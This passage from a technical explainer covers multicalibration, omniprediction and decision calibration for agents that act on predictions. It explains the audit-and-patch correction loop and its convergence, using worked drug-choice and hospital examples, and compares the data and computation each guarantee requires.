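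*Panprediction* (2025) addresses part of this gap by requiring both conditions within each group on a list. If new tasks are one of the listed groups, an agent that sees only new tasks gets the same guarantee. More generally, for any set of losses and competing rules, one can construct test functions such that multicalibration on them implies omniprediction. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) describes this result as folklore.

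An agent's self-assessed payoff can be wrong even when its predictor is an omnipredictor. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall average. Suppose that half of the tasks are certain to succeed, half are certain to fail, and none of the competing rules can tell them apart. A predictor that assigns 50% to every task is then an omnipredictor. A second predictor assigns 100% to the tasks that will succeed and 50% to the others. It is also an omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never makes a best response worse. But its average prediction is 75%, and only 50% of tasks succeed. An agent that uses it with a cutoff of 40% takes every task and does as well as the best competing rule, but succeeds far less often than it expects.

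A slightly stronger condition, loss OI, avoids this. It requires the difference between the agent's loss and each competing rule's loss to be the same for real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues show that loss OI implies both decision OI and hypothesis OI if one of the competing rules always takes an action whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome, such as declining every task. That rule's loss is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so the agent's loss must be too. An agent that wants to know how well it will do should therefore require loss OI or decision OI, not just an omnipredictor.

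### Rules outside the family

An agent whose selection rule is not in the family gets no guarantee. Suppose the predictor now correctly gives 90% to routine tasks and 50% to new ones, but the agent starts to prefer new tasks with short deadlines, of which only 20% succeed. If the groups don't account for deadlines, the agent expects to succeed at half of these tasks, and the predictor still passes every test in the family.

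Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the tests include every subset of cases, only predictors close to the true probabilities can pass. If they include only efficient tests, a wrong model can pass, and no efficient inspection will reveal the error. In the example of the bank that lends to applicants with a hidden key, a prediction of 50% for everyone passes any efficient test, but someone who had the key could pick out only the defaulters.

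Alur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people who override a predictor. Only the true probabilities serve every user if users may ignore the predictor in arbitrary ways, but one predictor can serve all of them if their habits are simple enough to list, for instance as small decision trees. On the cases where a user follows it, its squared error is nearly as low as that of any competing model. The theorem requires multicalibration on the users' habits and on the products of those habits with the competing models. Its error term grows as a user follows the predictor less often, so it guarantees nothing useful for someone who almost never does.

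Their data on chest X-rays suggest that experts make distinctions outside such lists. The study compared radiologists with eight algorithms from a public competition at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for about 30% of the 500 patients. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those without the condition while recognising 84% of those with it. A predictor that was unbiased only on groups defined by the eight algorithms could therefore be badly biased on the patients this radiologist picks out. The radiologists saw the same images as the algorithms, so a better model could in principle learn the distinction.

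The problem is harder when the agent has information the predictor doesn't receive. If x doesn't reveal whether a task is new, no function of x can give 90% to the routine tasks and 50% to the new ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) notes that a fully multicalibrated predictor may not exist when group membership isn't a function of x. Someone then has to add the missing information to x, or the agent has to stop selecting on it. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding the information, enlarging the class of tests to use it, and continuing to correct the old predictor instead of starting over.

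### Is it sensible to rely on a chosen family?

The main argument in favour is that the maker of a predictor only needs to know a family of rules that includes each user's rule, not exactly what each user will do. If the selection rule is a program, its designer can write down the groups exactly. The requirement also doesn't conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. Under the conditions that Globus-Harris and colleagues set out, a user can also tighten, relax or replace a fairness constraint later without training a new model.

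Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, sees the appeal but doubts how much of this works in practice. She became interested after several theorists told her that communicating uncertainty was easy because people could just use a multicalibrated model. She suspects multicalibration needs a lot of data, and asks what researchers should do when there are many possible diagnoses or patient characteristics. She also finds far fewer empirical results for multicalibration than for conformal prediction, a popular method that produces sets of outcomes likely to contain the true one.

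Hullman contrasts the theory with papers on medical risk prediction. One calls it utopian to demand correct risk estimates for every combination of patient characteristics and argues that ordinary calibration is enough to keep decisions from doing harm. Another considers the data requirements too extreme but still recommends testing for poorly calibrated groups.

The objection about data is strongest against checking every combination of characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations, and no hospital has enough patients to check them all. Checking 60 groups that correspond to actual selection rules requires much less data. Ordinary calibration prevents harm when a rule uses only the prediction and applies to the whole population, but not for the agent that takes only new tasks.

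Testing is also useful when nobody can correct the predictor. The agent with the new tasks could compare its predictions with its own results. After 100 tasks, its observed success rate would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 50%, which is enough to show that the prediction of 70% is wrong. But the comparison applies only to the rule the agent has been using, so an agent that changes its rule has to start counting again.

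## How is a predictor corrected when each correction changes the agent's choices?

A predictor's output determines which cases fall into each selected set, so correcting the predictor also changes the sets. In the two-drug example, the doctor gives drug 1 to severely ill patients, and the prediction for drug 1 is 0.3 too high in this group. Lowering the prediction by 0.3 removes the error, but the doctor then stops giving these patients drug 1. Nobody has checked whether the predictions are accurate for the choice she makes instead.

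Somani and colleagues conclude from their work on advertising that only a correction fitted to the selected cases removes the bias that selection causes, so correcting the predictor on all cases in advance doesn't avoid the problem. They also advise refitting whenever the selected population changes, and note that the correction itself can change it. This process might never end, since the agent could in principle cycle through the same sets of cases, with each correction leading it to a set that needs another correction.

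### Audit and patch

The standard method, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used for multicalibration, starts with any predictor and a collection of past cases. For each case, the data must cover every quantity that the predictor estimates. The doctor, for example, needs to know how well both drugs work in any set of patients she examines. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Work out which action the agent would choose in each case under the current predictions. This gives the current selected sets.
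2. For each set C, compute the bias D, which is the average outcome minus the average prediction. If the prediction is a vector, so is D.
3. If the bias is within the tolerance on every set, stop.
4. Otherwise, choose a set with too large a bias, add D to every prediction in that set, and go back to step 1.

The tolerance α usually applies to the bias multiplied by the share of cases in the set, Pr(C).

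The corrected predictor consists of the original predictor and a list of patches. To predict a new case, a computer starts with the original prediction and goes through the patches in order. For each patch, it checks whether the case, with its current prediction, belongs to the patched set. If so, it adds the patch's shift to the prediction.

The loop can stop only after checking the sets that the current predictor creates. So if it stops, the final predictor is unbiased, to within the tolerance, on the sets it creates.

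### Why the loop stops

Each patch lowers the predictor's mean squared error, whichever set comes next. Write |D|² for the sum of the squared entries of D. In a case that belongs to C, the patch changes the squared error from |p(X) − Y|² to

|p(X) + D − Y|² = |p(X) − Y|² + 2D · (p(X) − Y) + |D|²

The average of p(X) − Y over C is −D, by the definition of D. The middle term therefore averages −2|D|², and the squared error on C falls by |D|². Over all cases, it falls by

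Pr(C) · |D|²

In the two-drug example, half of the patients are severely ill, and the bias is −0.3 for drug 1 and 0 for drug 2, so the patch lowers the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045.

The proof doesn't depend on how the set C was chosen, so C can depend on the current predictor and on all earlier patches. The loop also can't return to an earlier predictor, because the squared error would have to rise for that to happen.

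The same calculation limits the number of patches. The loop patches a set only if Pr(C) times the largest entry of D, ignoring signs, is more than α. Each patch then lowers the squared error by more than α². If the prediction has d entries and both predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and M, the squared error is at most dM² at the start, and it can't fall below zero. Globus-Harris and colleagues use this argument in their work on combining models to show that there are at most

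dM²/α²

patches. (If a patch pushes a prediction below 0 or above M, moving it back to the nearest allowed value can only reduce the error further.)

For two drugs and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 20,000 patches. The actual number is usually much smaller, because patches can remove only the distance between the predictions and the true averages, not the randomness in the outcomes. In the example, the mean squared distance starts at 0.09, which lowers the limit to 900, and the loop needs only four patches.

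### Two ways to correct the two-drug example

Suppose the doctor checks only the prediction for the drug she chooses. She lowers drug 1's prediction for severely ill patients from 0.5 to their true cure rate of 0.2, and then prefers drug 2 for everyone. Drug 2's predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 are correct, so she makes no more corrections. She cures 50% of patients, as she expected.

If she instead corrects the predictions for both drugs on each selected set, the loop continues. Drug 2's predictions need no correction, so the table shows only drug 1's.

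| Patch to drug 1's prediction | Drug 1, severe | Drug 1, mild | Choice for severe, mild | Expected cure rate | Actual cure rate | Mean squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | drug 1, drug 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.090 |
| −0.30 for severe | 0.20 | 0.50 | drug 2, drug 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| +0.15 for everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | drug 2, drug 1 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.0225 |
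| +0.15 for mild | 0.35 | 0.80 | drug 2, drug 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01125 |
| −0.15 for severe | 0.20 | 0.80 | drug 2, drug 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

After the first patch, everyone gets drug 2, so there is one selected set. The predictions for drug 1 average 0.35 in that set, but the drug would cure 50% of these patients. Raising those predictions by 0.15 makes the doctor prefer drug 1 for mild cases, which divides the patients into two sets again. If she had patched both of the original selected sets at once, she would have reached the last row in one round.

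Her expectations are accurate at the end of either procedure, but she cures 50% of patients with one and 60% with the other. She can therefore predict her results accurately without choosing the best drugs. When she checks only the drug she chooses, she still believes that drug 1 cures half of mild cases, when it actually cures 80%. An agent tends to choose actions it overestimates, so those errors get checked, but an underestimate keeps it from choosing the action and may never be discovered.

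Correcting the whole vector doesn't guarantee the best choices either. Suppose neither drug's trial had recorded severity, so both predictions were 0.5 for everyone. The doctor would give all her patients the same drug, and both predictions would be right on average for that selected set. The loop would stop before making any patches, with a cure rate of 50%. The loop can only distinguish patients by the choices the agent already makes for them, or by sets that someone adds to the list.

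A patch can also lower the agent's payoff, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) show in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*. In a numerical version of their example, half of a hospital's patients are type A, who are never ill, and half are type B, who always are. The hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. A model predicts 40% for type A and 20% for type B, so the hospital treats nobody and is wrong about half of its patients. The predictions average 30% and the true rate is 50%, so the loop adds 20 points to both, making them 60% and 40%. The mean squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but the hospital now treats only the healthy patients and is wrong about everyone.

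The next audit would detect this, because none of the patients with a prediction of 60% are ill. But stopping the loop early, perhaps because the squared error is barely falling, can leave the agent worse off than before.

### One predictor for all agents with K actions

The doctor's loop has only two sets to check in each round. A company that wants its predictions to be decision-calibrated for every loss function with K actions has infinitely many. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues therefore searches for the worst of the straight-sided divisions that these loss functions create. It describes a division by K lists of weights w_1, …, w_K, and a prediction q belongs to the piece a for which ⟨q, w_a⟩ is largest. In each round, it looks for the weights that maximise the total bias

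Σ_a |E[(Y − p(X)) · 1(p(X) is in piece a)]|

where |…| is the length of a vector. The algorithm stops if the maximum is at most ε, the tolerance for decision calibration. Otherwise it adds each piece's average error to all the predictions in that piece.

To bound the number of rounds, let s_a be the share of cases in piece a and D_a the average error there. A round lowers the mean squared error by the sum of s_a|D_a|² over the pieces. The algorithm continues only if the sum of s_a|D_a| is more than ε, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the squared error falls by at least ε²/K. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2, so there are at most 2K/ε² rounds. For three actions and ε = 0.1, that is 600. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the bound. (With sharp boundaries, even the factor K is unnecessary, since the shares s_a add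 up to 1.)

This argument works only if the algorithm can find the worst division, which is the hard part. Computers usually solve such problems by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps based on how small changes affect the result. But a small change to the weights usually moves no prediction across a boundary, so the total bias stays the same, and it jumps when a prediction does cross.

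Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the sharp boundaries with soft ones. Each prediction belongs partly to every piece, in proportion to e raised to ⟨q, w_a⟩ (the softmax formula). With two pieces and scores of 2 and 1, a prediction belongs 73% to one piece and 27% to the other. The total bias now changes smoothly with the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a large number makes the boundaries almost sharp, so a predictor that passes the test for every soft division also passes it for every sharp one. However, gradient descent can miss the division with the largest bias, so the algorithm may stop while that bias remains.

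Soft boundaries also complicate the patch. If each case belongs partly to several pieces, correcting one piece changes the bias on the others, so the algorithm has to solve a system of linear equations to find K shifts that remove all the biases together. Tang and colleagues point out that the solution is sensitive to error when the averages come from a limited sample. If two pieces overlap almost completely, their equations are nearly identical, and a tiny sampling error can produce a huge shift. Tang and colleagues' own patch avoids the equations by moving the predictions a step of fixed length in the direction of each piece's average error, weighted by how far each case belongs to the piece.

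They also assume that agents respond softly, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(−β · predicted loss). A small correction to the predictor then changes these probabilities slightly instead of switching the agent from one action to another. The agent's predicted loss can be higher than that of the best response by up to (ln K + 1)/β, where K is the number of actions. With three actions and β = 100, the difference is at most about 0.02.

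### Following the model with the highest estimate

An agent that follows whichever of several models estimates the highest payoff is subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose an investor has two models, and every plan that either one recommends earns 8 on average. Each model's estimate is 10 on a random half of days and 6 on the other half, independently of the other model. Both models' estimates average 8, so neither model is biased. But at least one estimate is 10 on three quarters of days, so the investor expects an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 and earns an average of 8.

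*StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes the same effect in a system that chooses between candidate answers. When a verifier model gave individual answers a confidence of 80–90%, 92% of them were correct. When the system picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, only 78% of the picks in that confidence range were correct. Adjusting the confidence for the selection policy narrowed the gap without retraining the models.

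Globus-Harris and colleagues repair the bias by treating the choice of model as a selection rule. For every model i, they require

E[estimate of model i − payoff of its plan | model i has the highest estimate] = 0

The loop enforces this by patching each model on the set where it has the highest estimate. A patch can change these sets by giving a different model the highest estimate, but it still lowers the squared error of the model it corrects. With k models, the limit on the number of rounds is k times the limit for one model.

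The method corrects every model on each of these sets, including those where the agent follows another model, for the same reason that it corrects the estimates for both drugs. On days when the investor follows model 1, she can tell whether model 2's plans would have been better only if model 2's estimates are accurate on those days too.

Once the loop has finished, the agent's average payoff equals, up to the tolerance, the average of the highest estimate in each case:

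realised payoff = E[max over i of the estimate of model i]

An agent that follows whichever model gives the higher estimate can earn much more than it would by following any single model. Suppose model 1's plans are worth 10 on wet days and 4 on dry days, model 2's are worth 4 on wet days and 10 on dry days, and both models estimate these values correctly. If wet and dry days are equally common, following either model alone earns 7 on average, but following the higher estimate earns 10 every day. Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove a form of the swap-regret guarantee. Across the cases where the agent follows a given model, it couldn't have earned more by following any one other model in all of them.

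These comparisons are with the corrected models, not the original ones. The corrections make every model's predictions more accurate, but an original model may have recommended better plans than its corrected version, as the hospital example shows. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the combination beats the original models.

### Using policies that make no predictions

Some sources of advice, such as a rule of thumb or a program that learned by trial and error, recommend actions without estimating anything. Globus-Harris and colleagues give a second method for these. The agent keeps a single predictor of its own and audits it on the agent's selected sets and on the sets of cases where each outside policy recommends each action. After the loop, the predictor correctly estimates, to within the tolerance, the payoff of the agent's choices and of every outside policy. By the "no regret"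 argument for decision calibration, the agent then does at least about as well as every outside policy.

The doctor from the earlier example predicts a cure rate of 0.5 for both drugs and all patients. She has a colleague who gives drug 2 to severely ill patients and drug 1 to the others but can't say how well either works. Among patients to whom the colleague would give drug 1, the cure rates are 0.8 for drug 1 and 0.6 for drug 2. Among the rest, they are 0.2 and 0.4. Two patches make the doctor's predictions correct for everyone, and her cure rate rises from 50% to 60%.

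Now suppose the colleague gives each group the wrong drug, so the severely ill get drug 1. His cure rate is 40%. But his choices divide the patients into the same two sets, so the doctor makes the same two patches and still cures 60%. An outside policy can thus be useful for separating cases even when its recommendations are bad. The doctor has to find out what the colleague would recommend for each new patient, because the patches depend on it.

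The agent can also keep corrections from lowering its payoff by adding its original selection rule to the list of outside policies before the loop starts. The corrected predictor then estimates the payoff of the old choices accurately, and the new choices do at least as well, up to the tolerance.

This version maintains only one predictor, but its guarantee is weaker than the one for models. In the example with wet and dry days, it guarantees the agent an average payoff of at least 7, which is what each policy would average alone. The agent may earn more, but it isn't guaranteed the 10 it would earn by following the better model each day.

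### When there are too many plans to check

The number of selected sets grows with the number of actions, which can be very large if an action is a plan with many parts. Suppose a foundation has many regional offices, and each can fund any combination of 20 kinds of project that fits its budget. Each office then has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations to choose from. Most would never occur in the data, so the foundation couldn't check the predictions separately for each one.

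If the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its projects, 20 sets are enough for an accurate self-assessment. Let p_i be the predicted value of project i and Y_i its true value. The average self-assessed payoff minus the average realised payoff is

Σ_i E[(p_i(X) − Y_i) · 1(the plan includes project i)]

Each term covers only the cases in which an office funds that project, whatever else it funds, so the loop needs one set for each project. Noarov and colleagues use this technique for problems such as choosing a set of items, and Globus-Harris and colleagues build both of their methods on it. Any constraint can replace the budget, because the audit covers only the plans that the offices choose.

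To ensure that no single fixed plan would have been better, the foundation also has to make the predictions right on average over all offices. It can get the same guarantee for a subset, such as the rural offices, by repeating the 21 checks on those offices alone.

With so few sets, the foundation gets no guarantee about replacing one whole plan with another. The predictions for project 3 may be right on average over all the offices that fund it, yet too high for those that also fund project 7. Checking each project separately misses this error, which checking each combination would catch. The shortcut also fails if a plan's value isn't the sum of its projects' values, for instance because two projects serve the same people. The predictor then needs a separate entry for the pair.

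Many plans consist of shares instead of yes-or-no choices, such as a portfolio with 37% in one asset. Globus-Harris and colleagues divide the possible shares into intervals of width w and use one set for each asset and interval. Wider intervals group more dissimilar shares together, which adds an error of up to wMd for d assets with returns of at most M. Narrower intervals create more sets, and the remaining biases on them can total as much as αd/w. The best width is √(α/M), which gives a total error of at most 2d√(αM).

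With four assets, M = 1 and α = 0.0001, the intervals are one percentage point wide, there are about 400 sets, and the self-assessed payoff is within 0.08 of the realised payoff. The formula gives a limit of 400 million patches, so the loop must end, but the limit is a poor guide to how long it takes.

### When two models recommend different actions

Two decision-calibrated models can recommend different actions for the same person. Du and colleagues prove this with a construction like the following, in which a hospital again treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

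| Group | Share of patients | True risk | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both models are fully calibrated, since a fifth of the patients with a prediction of 20% are ill and all of those with a prediction of 100% are ill. Auditing either model on its own selected sets therefore reveals nothing to correct. But the models lead to different treatment for groups B and C, which together make up a fifth of all patients, and each model misses half of the patients in these two groups.

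Du and colleagues audit the cases in which model 1 favours one action, model 2 favours another, and at least one model estimates a payoff difference of more than α. Over these cases, the models' estimates of the average advantage of one action over the other differ by more than α, so at least one estimate must be more than α/2 from the true average. The algorithm corrects the model whose estimate is further from the data. In the example, it raises model 1's prediction for group B and model 2's for group C, after which both models recommend treatment for exactly the patients who are ill.

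Such a patch can still make the model's choices worse, as in the hospital example with types A and B, so the algorithm adds a second stage, which runs the audit-and-patch loop on the patched model within the disagreement set. Before the patch, the model recommended a single action for this whole set. After the second stage, its predictions are right on average wherever it recommends a given action, so that action is at least as good there as the old one, up to the tolerance. The number of times the algorithm resolves a disagreement doesn't depend on the tolerance, so in the idealised version with exact averages, the possible loss can be made as small as one likes by lowering the tolerance.

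The algorithm stops when every remaining disagreement set is small. With more than two models, reconciling them one pair at a time can fail because later patches to model 1 can bring back its disagreement with model 2. Du and colleagues instead choose one base model and compare it with all the others in each round. They find the largest disagreement and, on that set, patch whichever of the two models is further from the data.

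## How much data and computation do the stronger guarantees need?

The audit-and-patch loop needs the average error on each selected set, which in practice an auditor has to estimate from a limited number of records. The analysis is simplest when the records are independent draws from one fixed population and each record includes the outcome of everything the predictor estimates.

### A single selected set

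Suppose the outcomes in a selected set have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for outcomes between 0 and 1. The average of n outcomes then has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 0.5/√n. With 100 cases from the set, the auditor estimates the bias with a standard error of 0.05.

To get about 100 cases in which the agent takes the action, an auditor needs about 200 records if the agent takes it half the time, and about a million if the agent takes it once in 10,000 cases. Halving the standard error requires four times as many records.

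Fewer cases are enough to show that a harm is rare. If an action causes no harm in 59 cases, the auditor can rule out a harm rate above 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases.

An auditor who tests many sets at once needs somewhat more data from each, because with more estimates it is more likely that at least one is far off by chance. The number of cases needed per set grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 185 cases are enough to estimate the bias on one set to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. To do this for 60 sets at once, the auditor needs about 390 cases in each, and for 60,000 sets about 735.

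This calculation assumes that the auditor lists the sets before looking at the records. The audit-and-patch loop instead gets its later sets from corrections that it made using the data, and the predictions on such a set can look right when they aren't. Using fresh records in every round would solve this but is expensive when there are many rounds. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a cheaper method for predictors of a single number. With about

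log A / ε²

records, it produces a predictor whose error is at most ε on each of A listed tests, even if the tests depend on the predictions. For 60 groups and ε = 0.01, this is about 41,000 records. Such formulas leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing guarantees but not for planning a study.

### Large errors on rare sets

As in the audit-and-patch loop, the tolerance ε in these formulas limits the product of the bias on a set and the set's share of all cases. With ε = 0.01, predictions can be off by 10 percentage points on a set with a tenth of the cases, and by 100 points on a set with less than 1% of them.

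A general guarantee would need ε = 0.000005 to keep the bias within 5 points for an action that the agent takes once in 10,000 cases. At that tolerance, 1/ε² is 40 billion, but a million records are enough to estimate the bias on this one set of cases. The general formula gives a much larger number because it also covers large sets, which add much more sampling noise to the overall average than rare ones do. Someone who knows which rare actions matter should therefore check them separately.

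The weighting does no harm if the agent only wants to know its average payoff over all cases, but it can hide serious errors if the rarest actions are also the most important. Suppose a hospital performs an operation on one patient in 10,000, and the stakes are 1,000 for the operation and 1 for a usual decision. If the hospital overestimates the operation's success rate by 50 points, its estimate of its average payoff over all patients is only 0.05 too high, but its estimate for each operation is 500 too high.

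### How the guarantees compare

The table shows roughly how many records each guarantee needs. In the last two rows, the task is to check or correct an existing predictor.

| Guarantee | Records needed | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average on each of A listed sets | log A / ε² | 41,000 for 60 sets |
| Calibration of a single number | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration of a single number, with a fixed number of groups g | 2^g/ε² | 320,000 for 5 groups |
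| Multicalibration of a single number, when the number of groups grows with 1/ε | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration of a vector of d averages | 1/ε^(d+2) | 100 million for d = 2 |
| Decision calibration for K actions and C categories | polynomial in K, C and 1/ε | depends on K and C |
| Full calibration of probabilities for C categories | exponential in C | depends on C |

Full calibration of a vector needs so much data because it sets a separate condition for every vector the predictor can give. If a predictor gives each of six drugs one of ten possible cure rates, there are a million possible vectors. With ten drugs, there are ten billion. At 100 cases per vector, the auditor would need 100 million records for six drugs and a trillion for ten.

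Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) prove in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that even telling a fully calibrated predictor from a very bad one takes a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of categories. They consider a predictor that uses a huge number of clearly different probability vectors equally often. In one case, each outcome is drawn anew from the predicted probabilities, so the predictor is fully calibrated. In the other, each vector always comes with the same outcome, which was picked at random once. An auditor can't tell the two cases apart until some vector comes up twice. As in the birthday paradox, the number of records this takes is roughly the square root of the number of vectors, or about 1,250 for a million vectors and 125,000 for ten billion. The number of clearly different vectors grows exponentially with the number of categories,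 so its square root does too.

This result is about auditing. It takes this much data to check a predictor that distinguishes between cases, or to correct it without making it less accurate. Learning some fully calibrated predictor is easy, since a constant forecast of the average outcome is fully calibrated.

Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration needs far fewer records. An agent with two actions can divide the possible predictions along any straight boundary. There are infinitely many such boundaries, but with 10,000 records and seven categories, they divide the records in at most about 3 × 10²¹ different ways. The number of records needed depends on the logarithm of this figure, which is about 49, compared with about 6,900 for all possible ways of dividing the records in two.

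### Why multicalibration takes more data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how much data multicalibration needs when the predictor gives a single number. Calibration alone takes about 1/ε² records, as many as estimating an average, because a constant forecast is enough. Multicalibration has the same exponent if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. With g groups, there are at most 2^g combinations of memberships, and the learner can predict the average outcome for each combination. But if the number of groups grows with 1/ε, even as slowly as a power of its logarithm, the requirement rises to about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, this means a million records instead of 10,000. (At this tolerance, predicting the average for each combination takes 640,000 records for six groups and 1.28 million for seven, so it is the cheaper method only for up to six.)

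The proof uses a population with, say, 100 equally common types of case. Their success rates rise by about one percentage point from each type to the next, but each rate is shifted slightly up or down in an unknown pattern. Detecting a shift of about one point takes around 10,000 records of that type, so detecting all 100 shifts takes about a million. In general, there are about 1/ε types, and each needs about 1/ε² records.

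A learner who wants only ordinary calibration can avoid this work by giving many types the same prediction, so that the shifts cancel out. The groups in the proof prevent this. Because the rates rise steadily, any given prediction is too high for all types up to some point and too low for the rest. A small number of groups can approximate every such division, and so can detect a predictor that gives many types the same prediction.

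Once the learner meets this requirement, adding more groups takes relatively few extra records. Noarov and Roth's method needs about (1/ε + log G)/ε² records for G groups. For ε = 0.01, that is 1.04 million records for 60 groups and 1.14 million for a million groups. Knowing the selection rules in advance reduces the number of records much more than having fewer groups does. The 41,000 records for 60 listed sets are enough to make one average right on each set, whereas multicalibration requires a match at each of about 100 predicted values.

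The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs far more data: by the same measure, about 1/ε⁷ records, or 10¹⁴ for ε = 0.01. The first methods to reach 1/ε³ produced randomised predictors, which can give two identical patients different predictions. Fixing the random choices in advance prevents this but can destroy the calibration.

Noarov and Roth show this with two equally common types of patient, one that never recovers and one that always does. A predictor randomly announces a chance of recovery of either 1/3 or 2/3. It announces 1/3 with probability 2/3 for the first type and with probability 1/3 for the second. Among patients with a prediction of 1/3, a third recover, and among those with 2/3, two thirds do, so the predictor is fully calibrated. But if it picks one of these two numbers for each type and always announces it, its expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

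Fixing the choices does no harm if every type is rare, because the errors then average out over many types. If a type is common, the learner can estimate its recovery rate directly. But with a million records and ε = 0.01, types that make up between about one in a million and one in a hundred of all cases are too common for the errors to average out and too rare to estimate directly. Noarov and Roth therefore restrict the random predictions for each type to a confidence interval around its recovery rate. The interval is narrow for common types and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The resulting predictor has no randomness and still needs only about 1/ε³ records.

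### Predicting several quantities at once

The exponent for vectors follows from the same reasoning. If each of d averages has to be accurate to about ε, there are about (1/ε)^d vectors to distinguish. Each takes about 1/ε² records, so the total is about 1/ε^(d+2).

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for quantities that build on one another. One of its examples is a hospital that plans its beds using the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of patients' lengths of stay. Variance can't be multicalibrated on its own. Suppose half of the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance is 0 within each half but 1/4 over all patients, so no single set of variance predictions can be right for both halves and for the whole. If the hospital also predicts the mean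 stay, patients with different means no longer share a prediction, and the conflict disappears.

Predicting k such quantities takes about 1/ε^(k+2) records. At ε = 0.01, that is 100 million records for the average and the mean absolute deviation, and ten billion for the average, variance and skewness. A risk-averse agent may prefer to predict a quantile, such as the payoff it is 95% sure to reach, and the average payoff in the cases below it. These two also take about 100 million records.

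For the doctor with two drugs, multicalibration of both cure rates would therefore take about 100 million records at ε = 0.01. But her choice depends on only four averages, one for each drug in each of her two selected sets. She can estimate each average with a standard error of at most 0.01 from 2,500 cases per set.

### Nonlinear payoffs

Predicting more features of the outcome, the usual fix for nonlinear payoffs, also makes the predictions harder to check. Tang and colleagues prove that with m features, checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of √m records, even for an agent with only two actions. Their proof, which resembles the argument about the two worlds, uses m different predictions that straight boundaries can split into two groups in every possible way. An auditor who sees each prediction at most once can't tell a consistent bias from random scatter. For some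 families of payoffs the list of features is infinite, so no fixed number of records is enough.

The dependence on m disappears if agents respond softly, choosing actions with probabilities that change gradually with the predicted losses. Two loss functions that give nearly the same predicted losses then lead to nearly the same behaviour, so the auditor can treat them as one. The number of clearly different loss functions that remain doesn't depend on m. This argument fails for a sharp best response, because a tiny change in a predicted loss can switch the agent to another action.

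For soft responses, the algorithm of Tang and colleagues can correct any predictor without increasing its squared error. The number of records it needs is polynomial in the number of actions and grows as 1/ε⁴. They estimate that adapting the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues to limited data would take 1/ε⁶, which is 10,000 times as many records for ε = 0.01. However, a soft response adds a small loss for the agent. A sharper response reduces this loss but is closer to the best response, for which the lower bound holds.

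### Finding the biased set

An auditor with enough records may still be unable to find the bias in them. In the example with seven categories, the number of records needed depends on the logarithm of the number of divisions, but an auditor who searches exhaustively has to try all 3 × 10²¹ divisions. With two categories, the boundary is a cutoff that can go in only about 10,000 places among 10,000 records.

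Searching for a biased set is a form of machine learning. Each record has a residual, the outcome minus the prediction. If the predictions on some set are too low, the residuals there are positive on average, so a rule that picks out the set can predict the sign of the residuals better than chance. Finding such a rule is called weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because the rule only has to do noticeably better than chance, and "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule in the family fits the data well.

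Gopalan and colleagues prove that an efficient method for either task gives an efficient method for the other. For decision calibration, the rules are straight boundaries. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can agnostically learn such rules in polynomial time if a standard conjecture about random logical formulas is true. Zhao and colleagues' gradient search can miss the division with the largest bias, and these results make it unlikely that anyone will find a fast method that always finds it.

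The same paper proposes a weaker condition, projected smooth calibration, that an auditor can check efficiently. For any set of categories, such as all the skin conditions that are cancers, the total predicted probability must be close to that of some calibrated predictor. For C categories and a tolerance of α, the check takes time C^O(1/α), which is polynomial in C for any fixed tolerance. The exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks, and Gopalan and colleagues show that some growth is unavoidable under standard assumptions. Predictions that meet this condition can still mislead an agent with a sharp cutoff, like the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, so agents that rely on it should smooth their responses.

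The search is unnecessary when an agent's selection rule is known, because the selected sets form a short list. A computer can check 60 averages over a million records almost immediately.

### Leaving the search to a learning algorithm

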